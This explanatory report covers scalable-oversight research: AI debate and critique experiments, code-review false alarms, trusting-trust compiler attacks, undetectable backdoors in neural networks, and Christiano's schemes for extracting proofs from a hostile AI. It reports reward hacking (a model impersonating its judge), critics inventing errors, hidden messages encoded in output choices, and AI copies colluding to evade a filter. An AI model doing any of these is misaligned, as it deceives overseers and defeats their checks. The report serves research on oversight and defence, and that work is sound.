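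In the early experiments, the judge had to answer a question about a short story without reading it, while the debaters could quote from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters and human judges, and the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and others used language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Consultancy showed the opposite trend, but the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used a better calibrated judge and still found that accuracy rose with the debaters' skill.

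Khan's group also found that AI judges favoured longer arguments and answers in a particular position, and gave credit for unverified quotations. Word limits and swapping the order of the answers reduced these biases.

Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested whether debate still helps when the judge can see everything the debaters can. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), they added questions about mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. But compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read, and results on the other tasks were mixed.

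### Judges who can't check the code alone

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the strongest positive result on code since then. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it, and a critic running the same model agreed or disagreed. A weaker model, which saw the whole problem and solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 visual puzzles. The consultancy baseline had no critic, and the proposer defended only answers it had chosen itself.

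The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the solution itself in a reviewed sample of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
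| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objection. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before.

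Some of the gain depended on the judge's instructions. When these were simpler, the first pair's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effect of the critic's advantage from that of the models' general capability. In a follow-up from June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and instead described the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a consistent result on a set of factual questions, where more capable judges did better but more capable debaters gained no advantage over the judges.

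Further rounds of argument added almost nothing. In the successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate in 94–99% of cases, so the benefit came from having a competent second reviewer.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 human judgements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

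The judges' accuracy started below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a wrong belief about the topic. Debate corrected many of these beliefs, but the final accuracy of 57.6% was still not far above chance. Weighted voting among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Results for AI judges were inconsistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

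A single adviser can make people's judgements less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a consultant argued against their initial belief. People judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one consultant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people of true and false claims equally well when those people had little confidence to begin with, as is usually the case for someone reviewing unfamiliar code.

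### Training against a judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but until recently few people had tried it with capable models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. A weaker Gemini model judged each solution eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

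| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers. The critic's effect later in training matters more. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. This is very useful because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

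Bob also learned bad strategies. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fifty words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy to nearly the level she reached with the stronger judge.

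*Research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment with easier mathematics problems, a different weak judge and a single run per method. Alice's answers improved more than they did under consultancy, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In the four-turn version, Bob learned to write that the solution appeared correct and then attack it in his final turn, when Alice could no longer reply. Rejecting correct answers may not matter much for training, because a judge who is too harsh on everyone can still reward better solutions more often, but it matters a great deal to a user who wants a verdict on one program.

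Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training with less compute by generating 50 solutions to a problem and favouring those that a weak judge rates highly. On ten programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's ratings picked more wrong programs when the judge worked alone, but fewer when it also saw one critique of each program. Using the most damaging of many critiques instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. On Lean proofs, a critique also helped, but letting the proposer reply made the results worse. The judge there had to guess whether Lean would accept a proof, which a user could check by running Lean.

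*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports less encouraging results. With a fixed judge, debate held up better than consultancy as the AI systems grew more capable, but it barely beat combining the same judge's verdicts on random parts of each image. When the researchers also trained the judge, debate was only about as good as consultancy. Debate may therefore have helped in other experiments partly by compensating for a poor judge, a problem that better training of the judge could also address.

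### Solutions written for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train the producer to write solutions that are easier to check. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others at OpenAI did this with a prover-verifier game, in which a small model learns to recognise correct solutions and a larger one learns to write correct solutions that the small one accepts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that people working under time pressure also found the larger model's solutions easier to check.

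A model that has to be both correct and easy to follow tends to lose some accuracy, a loss known as the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by having one model solve the problem and another translate the solution into a form that a weaker system can check. The translation must be faithful, since otherwise the user would be checking a convincing solution that isn't the one the solver found.

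### Critiques that a user can run

Also in 2024, Nat McAleese and others at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), these critics caught more bugs than people working without help, and on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also invented bugs, though people working with a critic invented fewer than the critic did alone.

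A rater's preference shows that a critique was convincing. For some critiques, the user can find out whether they are true.

| Critique | What the user can run | What the user still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "This file crashes the program" | The program, on that file | Almost nothing |
| "This input gives the wrong result" | The program, on that input | What the right result is |
| "This bad program meets the specification" | A checker, on a proof that it does | Whether the program really is bad |
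| "The specification leaves out something important" | Nothing, until somebody gives an example | Whether the omission matters |

One of Arcadia Alignment's transcripts shows why working out the right result can be the difficult part of critiquing a program. The program had to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, its formula gives 6. One critique also got 6, so it found no error in that case, and the judge put the chance that the program was correct at 59%. Another critique got 4, and the judge put the chance at zero.

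Both critiques were wrong, because the answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach a neighbour and one to return to the centre. From there, it reaches the other neighbour in one step half the time, and otherwise takes two steps to revisit the first neighbour and return to the centre. If this last stage takes *x* steps on average, then *x* = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + *x*), so *x* = 3 and the total is 5. The judge reached the right verdict by relying on a false calculation. A short simulation of the walk would have given the user a better reason to reject the program.

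Arguments alone can also make a false critique look solid. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to find objections, unanimously endorsed a false claim of a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test refuted the claim.

Critics can also help with specifications, but a person then has to settle the dispute. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on another coding benchmark, the transcripts revealed cases where the tests didn't match the written description of the task. They used these cases to build a corrected version of the benchmark.

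### False alarms

A critic can catch every bug by objecting to everything. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of hardware designs came close to doing this, rarely missing bugs but routinely rejecting correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change the researchers tried. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers also tend to reject correct code in ordinary programs, and that more elaborate instructions could make this worse.

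A critic's confidence and knowledge are both unreliable guides to which of its alarms are real. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers from a different model family labelled 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. A keyword search attributed 187 of 1,995 false alarms to gaps in the reviewers' training. In 136 of these, the reviewers claimed that a tool or feature didn't exist, probably because they had never encountered it.

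False alarms are safe only as long as people keep reading the reports. The maintainers of the download tool curl permanently closed their bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that identified confirmed bugs below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote*. In March 2026, HackerOne paused a bounty programme for internet software for similar reasons.

AI systems can also make a bug finder's warnings faster to check. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), explanations from a language model cut the average time per warning from about 10 minutes to about 3. A project could go further and accept only reports that include a failing input, but it would then miss real flaws that nobody has triggered.

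### Where the experiments depart from the theorems

In theory, Bob wins by exposing one false step, but in Kenton and colleagues' experiment the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct. A solution with a false step can still end in the right answer, so the judge might have had to solve the whole problem, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. None of the debates on code described here used the halving search or divided a claim into subclaims, so they provide little evidence of how well those protocols work.

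The debaters were also far from optimal. Bob seems to have stopped improving about a quarter of the way through training. In a separate test where the researchers gave him the correct labels, he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An honest debater who can find a flaw may therefore still lose.

Most of these tasks have known answers, because researchers need those answers to measure accuracy. But users would want debate most for questions without known answers, such as whether a specification is adequate. Researchers can plant bugs in real programs so that they know what reviewers should find, but *RTLReviewBench* found that results on planted bugs hid how often reviewers missed real ones.

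Deliberate sabotage is the least tested case. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training soon overrode the instruction because correct answers received more reward. They call this a relatively mild test. A saboteur might solve every ordinary problem honestly and plant a fault only in the one program that matters, which would barely change its average accuracy. Training did not correct Bob, the critic, when the researchers instructed him to mislead a weakened judge. He kept inventing errors until training ended, and the judge kept accepting them.

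## Reusing an accepted output as a fixed component

A fixed component is an output that people accept once, freeze, and then reuse without consulting its producer, such as an accepted tool that a judge keeps for later debates. They freeze an exact file, together with the specification they accepted it against and the evidence that it meets that specification. The file is fixed only if its behaviour depends on nothing but its input and the machine that runs it. A program that downloads new instructions or sends questions to its producer's model isn't fixed, even if its own code never changes. A program that stores data between runs has to start from a known state each time. A neural network can be a fixed component if nobody changes its weights.

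| | Fixed component | Live AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other file shares | The provider can replace the model without telling users |
| Origin | Other people can rebuild it and compare the bytes, as dozens did with the Riemann proof | Users can rarely repeat the training |
| Testing | A tester can repeat a test a million times from the same starting state | The system may remember earlier tests or recognise a new one |
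| Examiners | People the producer never met can study a copy for years | Examiners question a system that can tailor its answers to them |

A matching hash shows only that two people have the same file, which may be a bad one.

### The case for freezing

The argument that freezing makes trust easier has three premises:

1. A frozen component can't adapt to the people who examine it.
2. Scrutiny accumulates, because whatever one examiner learns about the file is still true for the next.
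3. The component has a limited job, so people can work out what it may affect and confine it accordingly.

If all three hold, people could come to rely on a frozen output from a system that they would never trust live.

The producer can still adapt in advance, by writing a program that behaves well only on well-known test files or only until a certain date. But the code that does this has to be somewhere in the file, where an examiner has a chance of finding it, whereas a live system can change its behaviour after the examiner's last question.

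Attackers can study a reused component for just as long as reviewers can, and a weakness they find works against every user. Review helps only if the reviewers examine what actually runs and could recognise a fault if they saw it.

Reuse tends to extend a component beyond the limited job it was accepted for. One team may accept an archive parser for files that the team made itself, and another team may then connect the parser to the internet, where anyone can send it a file that declares a false size. Even if a component does exactly its job, many other components would have done it too, and the AI system that produced it chose which one to hand over.

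### A fault that leaves no trace in the source

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a fault that reading the source code would not reveal. A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into an executable file, which they mostly can't. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

Thompson first showed how information can remain in a compiler's executable after it is gone from the source. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, he had to write the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source once. After recompiling, he could replace the 11 with the new symbol, because the executable now translated that symbol to 11, and the number no longer appeared in any source file.

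He then used the same trick for an attack. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both changes into any compiler it compiled. He compiled this version once, installed it, and deleted both changes from the source. Every later compiler built from the clean source still had them.

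Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code. This applies to most verified programs, since their proofs are about source code. Only a few programs, such as Signal's library, have proofs about machine code, which his conclusion doesn't cover.

An attacker can also hide such a fault outside the compiler. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes one in strip, a utility that removes unneeded data from compiled programs. The fault survived a build of a real Linux distribution from its starting tools, and it could infect programs written in different languages.

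### Compiling twice

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gave the best-known reply. Suppose a user has a compiler's executable, A, and the source code from which A supposedly compiled itself. The user also needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else.

1. The user compiles A's source with T. The result, B, has different bytes from A, because T generates code in its own way. But B should behave as A's source prescribes.
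2. The user compiles A's source again, this time with B, which gives C.
3. The user compares C with A, bit for bit.

If A is clean, A and C both come from the same source, compiled by programs that behave the same way, so they should be identical. If A contains Thompson's fault and T didn't put the same fault in C, the two will differ and the comparison will fail. Wheeler proved the method correct and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler he corrupted on purpose.

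The test requires A to be deterministic, always producing the same bytes from the same source. T doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, but it must not contain anything that would interfere with this test. Wheeler points out in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the defender can choose T, or even write it, after the attacker has acted. Lean users were in a worse position when an attacker could try a false proof on every public kernel before submitting it.

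Passing the test shows that the executable matches its source code. Someone still has to read the source or prove something about it. Wheeler gives the example of a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio that quietly added calls to a monitoring service to the programs it compiled. His test would not typically detect such additions.

### A frozen neural network

Wheeler's method makes reading a program's source useful again, but a neural network has no source in this sense. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by training.

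*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a network for approving loans. The bank tests the network on past customers and finds it accurate. But the firm has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the network's answer for any customer by slightly altering the application. The firm could then sell applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the loan amount to guarantee approval.

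If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the firm can hide a backdoor in any network using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The network checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature on the rest and, if so, changes its answer. To find even one application that the backdoor affects, the bank would have to forge a signature, so freezing the network and testing it for years wouldn't help.

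A backdoor can be undetectable even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues show this for certain simple networks whose training starts from random numbers. The firm trains the network honestly on the right data, but chooses the "random" numbers to plant a backdoor. No efficient program can tell the result from a clean network, assuming certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

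*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that this result covers only networks with a single layer, whose weights come from a known random distribution. A later method also covers language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is far too slow to use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the secret key in one of the 2022 constructions gave no real advantage, because an outsider could efficiently find even stronger ways to fool the network.

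Their own backdoor works in deep networks if the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. The trainer knows a secret list of numbers, *z*, that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output, even though it changes the input greatly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two such different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. Unlike the 2022 backdoors, this one resists detection even by examiners with unlimited computing power. The statistical difference between clean and backdoored networks is roughly proportional to √(*m*/*n*), so it is tiny only if *m* is much smaller than *n*.

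This shows why a clean record is weaker evidence for a network than a proof is for a program, though it doesn't show that today's language models contain such backdoors. If the bank could write its lending rule as a specification, a proof would cover every application, including those with a secret signature, but banks train networks because they can't write the rule down.

The bank could ask for a narrower certificate, showing that no small change to an application flips the network's answer. If there were an efficient way to produce such certificates for honestly trained networks from their weights and training data, the bank could run it on the network it received. The method would succeed on a clean network and fail on a backdoored one, because no valid certificate exists for a false claim. That would detect the backdoor, so no such method exists wherever a backdoor is undetectable.

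Goldwasser and colleagues consider three remedies that don't depend on detection.

| Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|
| The firm proves that it ran an agreed training procedure, with random numbers it didn't choose | The proof takes much more work than the training, and the bank must already know which procedure it wants |
| The bank trains the network a little further | Backdoors based on signatures can survive |
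| The bank adds random noise to each application | The noise must be larger than the backdoor's changes, and too much noise makes the answers useless |

A bank can also limit what a backdoor could do by putting the network behind a small program proven never to approve a loan above a fixed amount.

### What the choice of output can carry

Even when a program comes with a proof, its producer can hide a message in the choice of which valid program to write. Suppose the program contains 1,000 places where the producer could choose between two equally correct options, such as the order of two lines. That makes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ valid programs, and by choosing one the producer can record 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of ordinary text. The message might be for a person who reads the code or for another AI system that later works on it. The producer can also exploit this freedom without sending a message,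 for example by choosing a valid program whose running time reveals a key.

Christiano raised this problem in two posts in 2010, about a powerful AI system that is hostile to its users. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* notes that the AI system can influence people by choosing which of several solutions to give. It has no such choice when a problem has a single answer that a program can verify. Christiano proposes running the AI system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program without revealing anything about what the program is doing. The user decrypts the output only if it passes an automatic check, also run under encryption. *FHE can't save us* puts the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times ordinary computing.

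Encryption doesn't help when a problem has many valid answers, and most theorems have many proofs. In his second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano warns that a valid proof could contain an encoded threat. His first remedy is a filter that checks the proof and tells the user only "yes" or "no". The filter always replies after a fixed time, such as ten minutes, so that the AI system can't send a message through the timing of the reply.

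The user can then extract a proof by asking more questions, each to a new copy of the AI system. The user rewards a copy if the filter outputs "yes" and destroys it otherwise. Suppose the copies know three valid proofs, written in binary as 0110, 1011 and 1100. The user asks for a proof of length 1, then 2, then 3, and gets "no" each time. For length 4, the filter outputs "yes". The user then asks for a proof of that length that starts with 0 (yes), with 00 (no), with 010 (no) and with 0110 (yes). The result is the shortest proof the copies know or, if several are equally short, the first of those in numerical order. If every copy does its best, none of them can influence which proof the user gets.

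This takes about two questions per bit, far too many for a long proof. Christiano's faster version needs about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion bits. The user spends about 40 of them finding the proof's length, halving the range each time, and the rest finding how many random constraints to impose. About half of all possible proofs satisfy each constraint. If there are *N* valid proofs, about *N*/2ᵏ of them satisfy *k* constraints, so the user adds constraints until only one valid proof remains, and the filter then lets that proof through.

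Commenters objected that the copies might cooperate. If they all prefer 1100, they can pretend not to know the other two proofs, and the search will end at 1100. The filter can verify a "yes", but it can't distinguish inability from refusal when the answer is "no". Christiano first answered that each copy would care more about its own reward than about anything later copies could achieve. He later added a note to the post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

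The simple filter still works for someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true, because they can use the theorem without reading the proof. Programs are harder to handle because people have to run them. A simple tool can remove comments and standardize names, but the producer still chooses the algorithm. A more detailed specification can narrow that choice, for example by requiring a running time that doesn't depend on secret data.

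A commenter on the first post thought people were very unlikely to learn to certify a whole AI system built by a hostile AI before they could build a friendly one themselves. Another suggested asking only for solutions to smaller problems that have a secure proof procedure, and a fixed component is usually that kind of solution.

### When one accepted tool checks the next

People often use an accepted tool to build or check others, which programmers call bootstrapping. For example, GNU Mes includes a small C compiler that its developers want to use to rebuild a whole operating system. To check its executable, people rebuilt it on three Linux distributions with three major versions of GCC, and later with another compiler, and got the same bytes every time. Wheeler welcomes the result but says it adds only limited confidence, because the rebuilds shared so much, including versions of GCC, a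 standard library and the Linux kernel.

Once an AI's checker is accepted, it might approve a compiler, which then compiles a faster checker, which approves the next compiler. If the same AI wrote all these tools, a fault in the first checker could let through later tools that preserve the fault, as Thompson's compiler did. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) examines coding agents that modify themselves, with each version writing the next. It finds that an attacker can plant a lasting fault by poisoning the benchmarks the agents use, although the attack doesn't always succeed.

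How much a faulty early tool matters depends on whether each step leaves a proof or only a verdict. If the new compiler comes with a proof that any checker can read, people can recheck the proof and no longer need to trust the tool that first approved it. For example, dozens of kernels can read the soundness proof of con-leche. If the early tool left only a verdict, every later step depends on that verdict being correct.

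### A hundred components

Suppose a system relies on 100 fixed components, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a hidden fault. The chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 1,000 components, it would be about 63%. To keep the risk for 100 components below 1%, each could have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault.

The figure of 0.1% is also hard to justify. Supporting it from experience with 95% confidence would require examining about 3,000 similar components and finding no faults. Even that would be little evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur could leave 3,000 components alone and plant a fault in the next.

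Faults in the components are not independent when the components share a compiler, a checker or a producer. Suppose the only possible fault is in a shared compiler, which has a 0.1% chance of corrupting everything it compiles. Each component is still faulty with probability 0.1%, but either all 100 are faulty or none are.

| | Independent faults | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one component is faulty | 9.5% | 0.1% |
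| Two particular components are both faulty | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 100 are faulty | Practically impossible | 1 in 1,000 |

Sharing a tool therefore isn't always worse. If any single fault breaks the system's guarantee, one well-examined compiler may be safer than 100 different ones. But if a designer relies on two safeguards being unlikely to fail together, building both with the same tool removes almost all of that protection. Components also have their own faults, so a shared tool adds its risk to theirs. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool. The copy added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps, according to an estimate that Wheeler quotes from the security firm FireEye.

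### New versions and withdrawn ones

A frozen component keeps its mistakes, so people eventually have to replace it. A new version has a new hash and is a new component, even if only one line has changed. If it has a machine-checked proof, rechecking takes little work, and people mainly have to review any changes to the specification. People can't take this shortcut with a neural network, because further training can change every weight, and the old test results then describe a different network. An unchanged file may also need another review if somebody moves it to a new processor or operating system. A trust manifest helps because it lists the assumptions to check against the new environment.

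The hardest case is a soundness bug in the checker that accepted the components. Suppose a team learns that its checker has had one for a year.

| What the team finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The faulty checker accepted a proof, and the team kept it | Run the repaired checker on the proof |
| The faulty checker accepted a proof that nobody kept | Treat the component as unproved until somebody supplies a new proof |
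| The proof passes the repaired checker | Keep the component |
| The proof fails | Withdraw the component, and recheck every proof that relied on its guarantee |
| A withdrawn component compiled or checked others | Rebuild or recheck them with a tool that doesn't depend on it |

The team should start with compilers and checkers, because their results decide which other components are in doubt.

After a bug is found, users sometimes need to recheck only some of the proofs they accepted. For example, Trail of Bits exploited a bug in a Lean string function, and Lean's axiom lists show which proofs that bug could have affected. The lists don't show which proofs the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" could have affected, so the safe response was to recheck everything. Rechecking is practical only for people who have kept the proofs, so even those who don't want to read an untrusted producer's proofs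 should store them where a checker can access them.

To withdraw a component, its maintainers also have to reach everyone who uses it. They can publish a signed list of withdrawn hashes, and each system can refuse to run any component whose hash is listed. But the list and its signing key become part of the trusted computing base. An attacker who blocks the list can keep a faulty version in use, and one who steals the key can shut down good components. Like nanoda's published fix, a withdrawal notice may also show attackers where to look for the flaw.

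Users who depend on a withdrawn component, such as a hospital whose records system needs it, may have to keep running it for a while. They can disconnect it from the network and give it only input they made themselves, which restores some of the limits it had when they first accepted it.
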